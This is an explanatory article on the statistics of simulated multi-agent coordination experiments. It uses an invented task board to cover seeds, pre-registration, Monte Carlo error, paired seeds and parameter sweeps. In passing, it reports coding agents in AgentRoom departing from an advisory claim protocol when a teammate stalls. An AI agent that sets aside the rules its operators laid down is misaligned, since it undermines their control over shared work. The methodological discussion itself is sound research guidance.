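# Pre-registered, multi-seed simulation of multi-agent coordination, and what it shows about deployment

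## What a simulated coordination experiment is and why researchers run one

A simulated coordination experiment uses a computer program to test whether a rule helps several agents work together. The researcher writes a program that simulates the agents and their environment, runs it with and without the rule, and compares what the agents achieved. Social scientists have used such programs for decades, calling the method agent-based modelling. Engineers have adopted it for teams of AI agents, which already write software together.

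*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to reach a set goal. A simulated agent can be as simple as a few lines of code that pick from a list at random, or it can be a large language model, a text-trained program that can follow instructions and write code. A coordination mechanism is a rule, institution or communication channel meant to improve the joint outcome of several agents, such as a reputation score, a fine, a vote or a shared to-do list. Deployment means real agents using such a mechanism on real tasks with real consequences.

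### A task board for twenty agents

In an invented example, 20 software agents share a list of 200 programming tasks. The mechanism is a board on which each agent claims a task before starting it, so that the others can choose something else. In each round, every agent picks one unfinished task and completes it, and completed tasks come off the list at the end of the round. The outcome measure, the number the researcher uses to judge the result, is the percentage of all pieces of work that repeat a task another agent has done.

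A run is one complete execution of the program, here from the first round until the list is empty. In each run, the agents pick their tasks at random and act in a random order. The computer makes these random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Running the same program with the same seed reproduces the run exactly.

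In the first round of one run without the board, agents 4 and 17 both pick task 63 and complete it, so the team does 20 pieces of work but finishes only 19 tasks. Collisions stay rare while the list is long, at about one a round, and become common as it shrinks. When the twelfth round begins, only seven tasks remain for 20 agents, so at least 13 pieces of work in that round are wasted. The run ends after that round, with 240 pieces of work done for 200 tasks, of which 40 (16.7%) are repeats.

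The researcher then runs the same seed with the board. Agent 4 posts a claim on task 63, and agent 17 reads the board and picks another task. The researcher has given each agent a one-in-ten chance per round of forgetting the board. An agent that forgets picks from all the unfinished tasks, including those that others have claimed, and posts nothing. After ten rounds the agents have done 200 pieces of work, including six repeats, and six tasks are left. In the eleventh round six agents finish these tasks, two that forgot the board repeat work on them, and the other twelve find everything claimed and stay idle. The total is 208 pieces of work, of which eight (3.8%) are repeats.

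The two conditions are the arms of the experiment, and in this pair of runs they differ by about 13 percentage points. One pair of runs is too few to report that difference as the effect of the board, because the seed also affects the result. Under another seed, one task in the arm without the board may remain open until a thirteenth round, when all 20 agents complete it. That arm would then have 260 pieces of work, of which 60, or 23.1%, are repeats. The share of repeats would have changed by more than six points under the same rules.

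Published experiments use seeds in the same way. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) compares several ways for agents to schedule meetings, and computes each seed from the trial number and the number of agents. For example, trial 5 with two agents uses seed 5002, which gives every coordination strategy the same meetings, attendees and rooms. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) tests a toll on crowding, and runs with the same seed have the same starting placements with or without the toll. The researcher can then compare the arms seed by seed, so a lucky starting position does not favour one of them.

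Working systems already use something like the board. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes a shared list from which agents claim tasks. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at once. Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it.

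The one-in-ten chance of forgetting is a guess, but such lapses do happen. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) traced a run in which two coding agents worked on the same feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. The shared workspace in *AgentRoom* (2026) rejects a claim on any file another agent holds, but its protocol is only advisory, and agents typically depart from it when a teammate stalls.

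*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports the closest published counterpart to the example, a test of Sarkar's own record-keeping system on simple synthetic agents. In the first of three arms, agents pick tasks freely. In the second, an agent must lock a task before working on it. In the third, agents use locks and also consult a shared record of what the team has completed. With 32 agents, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task when there was no coordination, compared with 64% with locks only and zero with locks and the record.

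The zero is less informative than it looks because agents in that arm skip completed tasks and cannot work on locked ones, which leaves almost no room for duplication. The 64% is more useful. A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but it doesn't stop an agent from redoing the task an hour later. The invented board avoids that problem only because it removes finished tasks from the list.

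### Reasons for simulating

Researchers could instead try the board on real teams, but the first obstacle is cost, because each team yields only one result. Agents who share a list cannot serve as separate subjects. If ten of the 20 could see the board and ten could not, the agents without it would keep redoing tasks that the others had claimed, and both groups' duplication figures would reflect the mixed team rather than the effect of having or lacking the board. The researcher therefore has to assign whole teams to one arm or the other.

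Running a whole team of agents is expensive. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, claiming tasks by writing lock files into a shared folder. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. Testing whether the lock files help by running ten such projects with them and ten without would cost about $400,000. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single long run of their system costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, so they ran most configurations only once.

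A simple simulation is far cheaper. The researcher with the invented board might want to vary the size of the team and the length of the list in a sweep, which is a planned set of runs over many values of a model's settings. Four team sizes and three list lengths give twelve settings. With two arms and 50 seeds each, that makes 1,200 runs, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds. The saving shrinks when the simulated agents are language models, because every decision then costs money.

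Failure can also do harm. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company in which one agent processes new hires, another provides their computer access and a third sets up their pay. A breakdown between these agents would affect real employees. In a simulation, researchers can cut the communication between agents, disable a tool or insert a malfunctioning agent, and observe the effects without harming anyone. In some settings, nobody could run a live trial at all. *Agent Mars* (2026) models a base on Mars with 93 agents in a seven-layer chain of command, so researchers can compare coordination policies under repeatable conditions.

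Simulation also lets researchers compare what happens to the same population with and without a change. A manager who introduces a board in March cannot see how March would have gone without it, but a simulated population can be "copied, controlled and rerun" (Wu and Xiao, 2026). *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, the paper that makes this point, simulates a society in which an agent who is treated badly tells four others chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions at which the relevant gossip was available fell from 75% to 1.3%. When Wu and Xiao replaced the private messages with a public record and left the agents' responses to gossip unchanged, the share stayed near 93%. With people, it would be very hard to change the channel and hold everything else fixed.

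The last reason is mathematical. For the arm without the board, pen and paper go a long way. If U tasks are unfinished, any one of them escapes all 20 agents with probability (1 − 1/U)²⁰, so the team finishes on average

U × [1 − (1 − 1/U)²⁰]

different tasks in that round. At U = 200 this is 19.1, or about one repeat among 20 pieces of work. At U = 20 it is 12.8, or about seven repeats. Adding the board and the forgetful agents makes the problem harder, because what an agent can choose now depends on who moved before it and on whether they posted their claims. If the agents also remember earlier rounds and send each other messages, the possible histories soon outgrow any usable formula.

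*Why Agents?* (Axtell, 2000) distinguishes three uses of agent models that fit this progression. When equations describe a process completely and researchers can solve them, simulation presents the solution or estimates it by repeated random draws. When the equations exist but nobody can solve them fully, simulation shows how the results depend on the assumptions and can turn up counterexamples to a general claim. For some problems, writing down equations is not useful, and simulation may be the only systematic way to explore them. The bare list of tasks belongs to the first group, and a board shared by language models almost certainly belongs to the last. Assuming perfectly rational agents does not help much either because, as a National Academies Press volume notes, deducing optimal behaviour for every agent is computationally intractable in a multi-agent system of any complexity.

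### Three inferences from the program to the world

Suppose that, with 50 seeds per arm, duplication is about 18% without the board and about 4% with it. This result covers 100 runs of one program. A company deciding whether to give its own agents a board would have to make three further inferences to apply it.

The researcher must first infer the model's behaviour from a sample of runs. Fifty seeds give only some of the runs the program could produce, and a different fifty would give slightly different averages. Using more seeds makes the inference more reliable, and how many are enough depends on how much the runs vary and how small an effect would matter. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) studied teams of coding agents over 1,902 runs and treated each run as the unit of analysis, however many messages the agents exchanged within it. They collected ten runs for most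 combinations of team size, team structure and file policy, and describe any single run as one sample of what a combination can produce.

A result from the invented program may not hold for the mechanism in general, because the program includes choices that are not essential to the idea of a board: 20 agents, 200 tasks, a one-in-ten chance of forgetting, and random picks. The random picks may matter a good deal. Carlini reports that his agents mostly took up the "next most obvious" problem. Agents who agree on what is obvious will collide far more often than agents who pick at random, so the simulation may understate the duplication that occurs without a board. Sweeps address this doubt by varying the settings and the rules. Sarkar varied the size of his team from 2 to 32 agents and found that, without coordination, duplication rose with team size. Replication goes further, because a second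 group writes its own program from a description of the mechanism and so does not inherit the arbitrary choices in the first group's code.

The inference from the model to a deployment is the hardest of the three, as the task board illustrates. In the simulation, reading the board takes no time and no agent waits for another. At the software company Cursor, agents coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task under a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that 20 agents slowed to the effective throughput of two or three, with most of their time spent waiting. Another account from Cursor puts the figure at one to three. The simulated board cannot produce this queue under any seed, because the program doesn't model waiting. The outcome measure would also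 miss the problem, since agents that spend most of their time waiting duplicate very little work.

Researchers can support an inference from simulated agents to real ones through validation or a live trial. Validation means checking that the model resembles its target closely enough for the intended use, for example by comparing simulated lapses and delays with the logs of a working team. In a live trial, researchers try the mechanism on real tasks. Without either, a simulation's percentages describe only simulated agents. Sarkar says that the magnitudes in his own simulation will differ for real agents on real repositories.

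All three inferences let the researcher make choices after seeing the results. The researcher can stop adding seeds once the average looks good, publish only the settings in which the board helps, or compare the model with whichever week of live data it matches. A researcher can do any of this in good faith, because they can usually find a respectable reason for preferring the favourable version.

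Pre-registration guards against such selection by putting the design, predictions and analysis in a time-stamped public record before the main runs. When Destefanis and Aste extended one of their tasks to larger teams, they wrote down their predictions and exactly how they would test them before collecting any of those runs, and they later released the records. They also decided in advance to double the number of runs per condition from ten to twenty for teams of up to 16 agents, to test more precisely whether messaging stops growing in large teams. If they had decided this after seeing ten runs, readers could not have told whether they wanted more precision or a different answer. For the task board, the record would list the seeds, the twelve settings of the sweep, the formula for duplicated work and the smallest reduction worth having. If a live trial is to follow, the record would also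 state which result from the live team would count against the model.

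## What repeated seeds measure and how many runs are needed

To infer a model's behaviour from a sample of runs, a researcher has to know what changes between runs. Repeating a simulation with new seeds measures only how much the result depends on the chance events in the program. The task board program doesn't include agents that crash halfway through a task, so even a thousand seeds would provide no information about them.

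### What a seed fixes and what it leaves free

In a simulated coordination experiment, a seed can fix the initial state (such as where each agent starts), which agents meet or trade with each other, and noise (such as lapses in which an agent forgets the board). If the agents learn, the seed also fixes the random exploration they learn from. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, points out that a seed in such a model represents an entire course of training, not a single random draw.

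Programs differ in how much the seed controls. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, runs with the same seed share the starting placements and the times when each agent decides, but not the random draws by which agents choose their actions. Two arms with the same seed therefore start from the same position but can diverge by chance.

Language models add randomness that the experimenter's seed may not control. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token at each step, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), researchers commonly assume that temperature zero and fixed seeds are enough to make results reproducible.

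That assumption often fails because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that hosts a language model processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still vary for the user, who doesn't control which other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. In a multi-agent run, the other agents then read a different message, and the rest of the run can change.

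In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) study a single language-model agent that must decide when to use actions to recheck stored facts in a simulated world where paths close and prices move. Each run saves a fingerprint of its program files, task schedule, schedule of changes and seed. They disclose that the fingerprint specifies the simulated world, but the model's sampling on their servers stays random. Repeating a seed therefore reproduces the world and the general distribution of results, but not the numbers of any one run. Wu and colleagues ran the servers themselves, whereas a researcher who rents a model over the internet usually knows less about the hardware and nothing about the other requests in the batch.

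Exact repetition is possible, but it lowers throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the result. The company then got identical output from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, the small open model that Wu and colleagues also used, but throughput fell by about 61.5%.

Where that is impractical, researchers can measure the remaining randomness. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) scores a model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and software settings and calculates how much its accuracy varies. In a coordination experiment, the simplest check is to run the same arm twice on the same seed. Any difference between the two runs comes from something the seed does not control.

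### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The 20 simulated agents in each run of the task board share one list of tasks, so their results are not independent. If many tasks happen to stay open until the last round, all 20 agents waste effort. Agents in the same run therefore have more similar results than agents in different runs. Fifty runs involve 1,000 agents but provide less information than 1,000 independent observations would, and an extra agent adds less information than an extra run.

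A standard formula gives the size of the error. Suppose there are n runs of m agents each, that individual agents' results have variance σ², and that two agents in the same run have correlation r. The variance of the overall average is

(σ² / nm) × [1 + (m − 1) r].

With 20 agents and r = 0.5, the bracket equals 10.5, so the 1,000 agents carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported uncertainty about a third of what it should be. Averaging within each run and then analysing the 50 averages avoids this problem and doesn't require an estimate of r.

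Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication, and Wu and colleagues list it among the pitfalls of evaluating an agent's memory. One part of their study had 1,016 matched pairs of items from eleven seeds. They calculated the uncertainty from the seeds and estimated an advantage of 4.9 percentage points for their method, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 6.6.

Successive moments within a run are not independent of one another, and neither are its agents. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a network of 80 agents and a language model that designs campaigns to make them cooperate. In the unconstrained arm, the program picks the campaign that is expected to raise cooperation most. The naive arm rejects campaigns that break fixed rules, such as a ban on appeals to fear. The governed arm applies the same rules, also penalises pressure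 on the agents, and runs the campaign it selects at reduced strength.

The main table in de Curtò and de Zarzà's paper reports the average and standard deviation of the last 15 time steps of a single run. It gives the agents' autonomy in the unconstrained arm as 0.867 ± 0.008. The 0.008 describes how much that run fluctuated near its end, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the result. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, autonomy in this arm averaged 0.892, with an interval of 0.877 to 0.905.

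They write that every single-run value lies inside the matching five-seed interval, and that this shows the first seed was not an outlier. But in their tables, eight of the 15 values lie outside. These misses don't make the first seed an outlier, because a confidence interval for an average is narrower than the spread of individual runs, and ordinary runs often fall outside it.

Averaging over whole runs can also mislead when the runs end in two different ways. Without the board, every round of the task-board simulation involves exactly 20 pieces of work, so a run that ends after 12 rounds has 16.7% repeats and one that ends after 13 has 23.1%. If 38 of 50 runs end after 12 rounds and 12 end after 13, the average is 18.2%, although no run can have a repeat rate between 16.7% and 23.1%.

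That does little harm here, but suppose that claims on the board never expire and that an agent sometimes crashes while holding one. Forty-five runs finish in 11 rounds, and the other five stall until the program stops them at round 100. The mechanism is fast in nine runs out of ten and fails completely in the rest, but the average of 19.9 rounds makes it look only somewhat slow. A company deciding whether to use it would want to know both its usual speed and how often it fails.

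*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024), a guide to simulations that test statistical methods, advises researchers to look at the whole distribution of results, since an average hides skew and multiple peaks. When the outcomes are clearly separate, a count is more informative. *Spatial Pattern Formation* reports such a count for bands of agents that travel together around a ring. The bands appeared in none of ten seeds when cooperators and defectors learned at the same rate, and in all ten when cooperators learned four times as fast.

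### The Monte Carlo standard error and the number of runs

The Monte Carlo standard error is the uncertainty in a simulated estimate that comes from having made a finite number of runs. For an average over n independent runs with standard deviation s, it equals

s / √n.

The 50 runs without the board have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so their average of 18.2% has a standard error of 0.4 points. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If five of 50 runs stall, the estimated failure rate is 10% with a standard error of 4.2 points, which leaves the true rate rather uncertain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so halving one takes four times as many runs.

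Few authors report this number, even among specialists in statistics. Siepe and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from three psychology journals and found that 77% gave no measure of the uncertainty in their results and only 8% justified the number of repetitions. The median was 900 repetitions per condition, so the uncertainty was probably small in many of these studies. Experiments with learning agents or language models rarely have that many repetitions.

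Researchers can use the same quantity to plan how many runs they need. Suppose that in a messier version of the task board, tasks take unequal amounts of time and some agents work faster than others. Pilot runs give a standard deviation of 6 points in each arm. The company would not use a board that cut repeated work by less than 3 points, so 3 points is the smallest effect of interest.

The researcher also has to choose a false alarm rate and a level of power. A two-sided 5% test gives a false alarm in 5% of experiments in which the arms do not truly differ, counting errors in either direction. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, and 80% is a common choice.

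With n independent runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An estimate passes the test if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

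Here the formula gives 2 × 36 × 7.85 / 9, or about 63 runs per arm and 126 in total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by trial and error, applies the same formula to runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs 99 seeds.

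The least certain input to such a calculation is usually the standard deviation, which tends to come from a small pilot. If a pilot of five runs gives a standard deviation of 6 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 17.2 points (assuming roughly normal results), and the required number of runs per arm anywhere from 23 to about 520. A pilot of 20 runs narrows the range for the standard deviation to between 4.6 and 8.8 points, which makes the estimate of how many runs are needed much less uncertain.

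### Paired seeds

Much of the variation between runs is unrelated to the mechanism. One seed may place several long tasks near the end of the list, which raises the amount of repeated work with or without the board. If both arms run on that seed, subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes most of this shared effect.

Write Y₁ for the result with the mechanism and Y₀ for the result without it on the same seed. The variance of their difference is

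Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

where ρ is the correlation between the two arms across seeds. The paired estimate is the average of n such differences, so its variance is this expression divided by n. With independent seeds the last term vanishes, because the luck in one arm is unrelated to the luck in the other. If both arms have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the paired estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, and pairing has multiplied the variance by 1 − ρ.

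For the task board with ρ = 0.8, the differences have a variance of 2 × 36 × 0.2 = 14.4, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The experiment therefore needs 14.4 × 7.85 / 9 pairs, which rounds up to 13. This formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the researcher will have to estimate it from those few pairs. Correcting for that raises the number to about 15 pairs, or 30 runs, compared with 126 runs for independent seeds. At $1,000 a run, a price within the range that Zhang and colleagues gave for their coding agents, pairing would save $96,000.

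Sharma tested the idea on a simulated economy of 100 households and a government that learns how to set taxes. In one arm, the government could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained the government towards three goals: a higher gross domestic product (GDP), less inequality, or a mixture of the two. For each goal, Sharma ran both arms on the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs. Across the seeds, the correlation between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

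Under the mixed goal, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. This coefficient measures inequality on a scale that runs from zero, when everyone owns the same amount, towards one. Analysing the runs as pairs gives a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027, which indicates a real reduction. Analysing them as if the seeds had been independent gives an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which is compatible with no change. The second interval is 4.6 times as wide, so an experiment with independent seeds would need about 21 times as many runs to get an interval as narrow as the first.

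Both intervals come from the same 44 runs; Sharma did not make a second set on different seeds. Their widths follow from the variance formula once the correlation is known. The study provides evidence that the correlation can be very high even in a model whose agents learn, where one might expect a tiny change in the rules to alter the course of training. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles on, and that a basic income only shifts the outcome within that regime. Sharma acknowledges that the study covers only one simulator and one policy.

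Pairing helped less when the government pursued GDP alone. The correlation for wealth inequality was 0.68, and the paired interval (−0.054 to 0.006) still included zero. Sharma writes that inequality of both wealth and income fell when the government aimed only at reducing inequality. The appendix supports this for wealth but not for income, where the estimate is a rise of 0.002 with an interval from −0.021 to 0.026.

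The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the two mechanisms' results across seeds. If the correlation is zero, pairing gains nothing, and if it is negative, the paired estimate is less precise than an unpaired one. A negative correlation could arise if the seeds that suit one mechanism defeat the other.

Drawing all random numbers from a single sequence, a common programming choice, can also destroy the correlation. Suppose the task-board program does this, and each agent in the arm with the board uses one extra number per round to determine whether it forgets to look. From the first agent onwards, every pick in that arm uses a different number from the corresponding pick in the other arm, and the two runs soon have little in common despite sharing a seed. The remedy is to use separate sequences for task lengths, picks and lapses.

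Randomness on a language-model server limits the correlation between arms, and no such remedy can raise that limit. If the seed accounts for half of the variance in each arm and the server for the other half, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5, and pairing can save at most half the runs. To guard against differences between machines, Wu and colleagues sensibly ran both arms of each comparison on the same server for a given seed.

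Pairing makes the estimate of an average difference more precise, but it doesn't help detect rare events. Fifteen pairs may be enough to measure the board's average benefit, but a rare event may not occur in only 15 runs of each arm.

### What a handful of seeds can show

The problem of too few seeds became prominent in deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and each run takes hours or days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings. When the paper split these runs into two groups of five, the groups seemed to come from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one misleading split does not show that such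 splits are common.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that tests on five seeds can find a difference between two algorithms that perform equally well. Colas and colleagues ran two such algorithms on the same cheetah task with five seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.031. A second test, which resamples the observed runs, also found a difference. Every paper in a review by Henderson's group had used five seeds or fewer, and Colas and colleagues note that some researchers averaged only their best runs. Sharma cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) among the works calling for closer attention to variability across runs.

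The number of runs varies widely among multi-agent studies from 2025 and 2026. Sharma used 22 seeds and *Spatial Pattern Formation* used ten, and both treated the seed as the unit of replication. Destefanis and Aste mostly made ten runs per combination, while Zhang and colleagues mostly made one. Wu and colleagues, who studied a single agent, used five seeds for their main comparison, eleven for a harder version and three for most of the alternative methods.

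With five paired seeds, Wu and colleagues found that their method beat a simpler one by 10.0 points, with an interval of 8.6 to 11.4. Five seeds were enough because the effect was large and the differences between seeds were small. For a smaller effect, they had three paired seeds and estimated 3.3 points, with an interval of −4.1 to 10.8, which they reported as unresolved. The interval is wide partly because the standard deviation was estimated from only three numbers, so it extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

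Few seeds are weakest as evidence that something never happens. If a mechanism fails in a fraction p of all runs, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives an unbroken series of successes a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. A mechanism that collapses in four runs out of ten could still complete five runs without collapsing. After 30 runs without a failure the bound is about 10%, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. When the number of runs, n, is large, 3/n is a good approximation. Travelling bands appeared in all ten seeds, but by the same bound, up to 26% of all seeds might produce no band.

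Small samples also limit significance tests, even those that make few assumptions. An exact rank test ranks all the runs together and compares the two arms' ranks. With five runs in each arm, the first arm's runs can occupy 252 different sets of ranks, all equally likely if the mechanism has no effect. In the two most extreme sets, every run in one arm ranks above every run in the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.0079, however large the effect.

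de Curtò and de Zarzà ran into this limit. They compared their three arms on five measures: cooperation, autonomy, integrity (roughly, the absence of misleading claims), fairness, and an overall ethical score that multiplies the other four. Three arms make three pairs, and five measures for each pair make 15 comparisons, the number for which they corrected. A correction is appropriate because 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 54% of the time. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 0.05 to 0.0033.

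On four of the five measures, every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained run, with a p-value of 0.0079 each time. De Curtò and de Zarzà report that none of the 15 comparisons was significant after the correction, and they attribute this to the small sample. Specifically, 0.0079 is the smallest p-value the test can produce with five runs per arm, so no result could have met the corrected threshold of 0.0033. With six runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value would have been 2/924, or 0.0022, and the same perfect separation would have been significant.

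The results are strong evidence that governance had an effect in this model. The two arms did not overlap, and a t-test, which takes into account how far apart they were, would have cleared the corrected threshold on the effect sizes that de Curtò and de Zarzà report. The evidence for a difference between the governed and naive arms is much weaker. Their overall ethical scores were 0.737 and 0.726, with a p-value of 0.22 before any correction. This comparison isolates the value of adding penalties and weaker doses to the fixed rules, and de Curtò and de Zarzà conclude from it that rules alone are insufficient. Five seeds are too few to support that conclusion. For an effect of the size they estimate, the planning formula calls for about 16 runs per arm, even without allowing for 15 tests.

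Every arm used the same five seeds, so a paired analysis was possible, but a paired rank test could not have reached significance. Even if all five pairs favoured the same arm, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the 5% threshold before any correction for multiple comparisons.

| Runs per arm | A recent study with this number | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures | Smallest p-value in an exact rank test of two independent arms |
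|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wu and colleagues, most alternative methods | 63% | 0.10 |
| 5 | de Curtò and de Zarzà | 45% | 0.0079 |
| 10 | *Spatial Pattern Formation* | 26% | 0.00001 |
| 22 | Sharma | 13% | below 0.00001 |

### When any difference becomes significant

Simulations that need little compute have the opposite problem. White and colleagues argued in 2014 that a modeller can make any difference statistically significant by doing enough runs. A field biologist has a limited number of plots, so a small p-value gives some indication of the effect's strength. But a modeller chooses the sample size, so the p-value may reflect little more than the number of runs. The usual hypothesis of no difference is also rarely credible in a simulation, since the researcher has knowingly written two programs that differ.

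Suppose a change to the wording on the task board reduces repeated work by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting this with 80% power would take about 57,000 runs per arm, which a laptop could finish in about an hour. The result would be statistically significant, but the reduction would be too small to be useful.

The objection is correct about p-values, but it does not apply to the estimate or its uncertainty. In this example, a typical experiment would find an effect of 0.1 points with an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. The company wanted a reduction of at least 3 points, and the whole interval is far below that. More runs have made it clearer that the wording's effect is too small to matter. If the whole interval had been above 3 points, the change would have been worth making. An interval from 1 to 5 points would have left the question open, and the company would have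 needed more runs.

This only works if the researcher sets the smallest effect of interest before seeing the results. Siepe and colleagues recommend specifying a relevant difference in advance and doing enough runs to make the Monte Carlo standard error small relative to it. They know of no general standard for what counts as relevant and leave that decision to the researcher in each case. For a coordination mechanism, a natural starting point is the time agents spend using it. If reading the board takes up 3% of the agents' time, it must save more than that in repeated work to produce a net gain.

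The effect also needs to be in units that mean something outside the model. A popular alternative, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation between runs, and by convention a value above 0.8 counts as large. In a simulation, that standard deviation depends on how much randomness the researcher put into the program. de Curtò and de Zarzà report a d of 10.7 for autonomy and describe such effects as overwhelming in practical terms. The underlying difference is 0.097 on a scale from zero to one, and d is so large mainly because the runs hardly vary.

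That difference is also partly built in. The program calculates autonomy by subtracting a multiple of the agents' average exposure to campaigns, weighted by how susceptible they are. The governed arm cuts each dose of exposure by 30% and makes it fade faster, so higher autonomy there was predictable without a significance test. The runs measure the size of the increase, which is 0.097. Whether that is worth the accompanying fall in cooperation from 0.860 to 0.761 depends on the purpose of the mechanism, and running more seeds can't settle it.

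## Varying the settings, the run length and the rules

Extra seeds make an estimate more precise, but only for one version of the program. To learn whether the task board works in general, a researcher has to change the settings, run the program for longer and rewrite rules that seemed unimportant.

### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose the researcher varies five settings of the task board: the number of agents, the number of tasks, the chance of forgetting the board, the time a claim takes to appear on it, and how often agents pick the most obvious task instead of a random one. Each setting has four values. The smallest plan is a one-at-a-time sweep, which changes one setting at a time from a baseline. It needs 16 combinations, made up of the baseline and three other values for each setting. With 15 pairs of runs per combination, that makes 480 runs.

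A one-at-a-time sweep cannot detect interactions. Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the baseline, agents pick at random, claims appear immediately, and the board reduces repeated work by about 13 percentage points. If every agent instead prefers the same obvious task, then without the board all 20 agents do that task in the same round, and 95% of the team's work is repetition. With the board, only the agents that forget it collide, so repetition falls to about 11% and the board's benefit rises to 84 points.

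If the agents pick at random but each claim takes a full round to appear, the board has no benefit, because by then the task is finished and off the list. Slow claims therefore remove the board's entire 13-point benefit, while obvious picks add 71 points to it. When both apply, the benefit is zero, because late claims are useless however the agents choose their tasks. A sweep that changes one setting at a time never runs this combination, and adding up the separate effects would wrongly predict a benefit of 71 points.

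A full-factorial sweep runs every combination of the chosen values, so it can find any interaction among the settings. Five settings with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. A sixth setting would raise the number to 4,096.

A space-filling sweep spreads fewer combinations over the whole range. In one common type, the Latin hypercube, the researcher divides the range of each setting into, say, 100 slices and draws 100 combinations so that every slice of every setting appears exactly once. At 15 pairs each, that takes 3,000 runs. If only two of the five settings matter, the full factorial tests only 16 different combinations of those two, 64 times each, while the Latin hypercube tests 100. But the Latin hypercube's combinations typically differ in all five settings at once, so the researcher needs a statistical model to work out which setting caused a difference. Rules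 also need separate treatment, since there is nothing halfway between two ways of breaking a tie.

### The cost of 1,024 cells

At 15 pairs per cell, the full factorial takes 1,024 × 15 × 2 = 30,720 runs. A laptop could finish that many simple runs in well under an hour. The same number of runs with coding agents, at $1,000 each, would cost about $31 million.

Testing every cell separately also produces false alarms. Even if the board has no effect in any cell, the researcher should expect about 51 significant cells at the 5% level, and the board will seem to help in roughly half of them. Using the same 15 seeds in every cell doesn't change the expected number, but an unusual set of seeds can then affect neighbouring cells in the same way. The false alarms therefore tend to cluster, and a cluster looks like a region of settings where the board works.

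Picking out the best cell is even more misleading. With 15 pairs and a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the estimate for each cell has a standard error of about one point. If the board had no effect in any cell, the largest of 1,024 independent estimates would still be, on average, about 3.2 standard errors above zero. The board would therefore appear to cut repeated work by about 3.2 points in its best cell, which is more than the company's smallest effect of interest, 3 points.

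The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test from 0.05 to about 0.00005. This would limit false alarms, but with 15 pairs per cell, the tests would miss a real 3-point reduction more than four times out of five.

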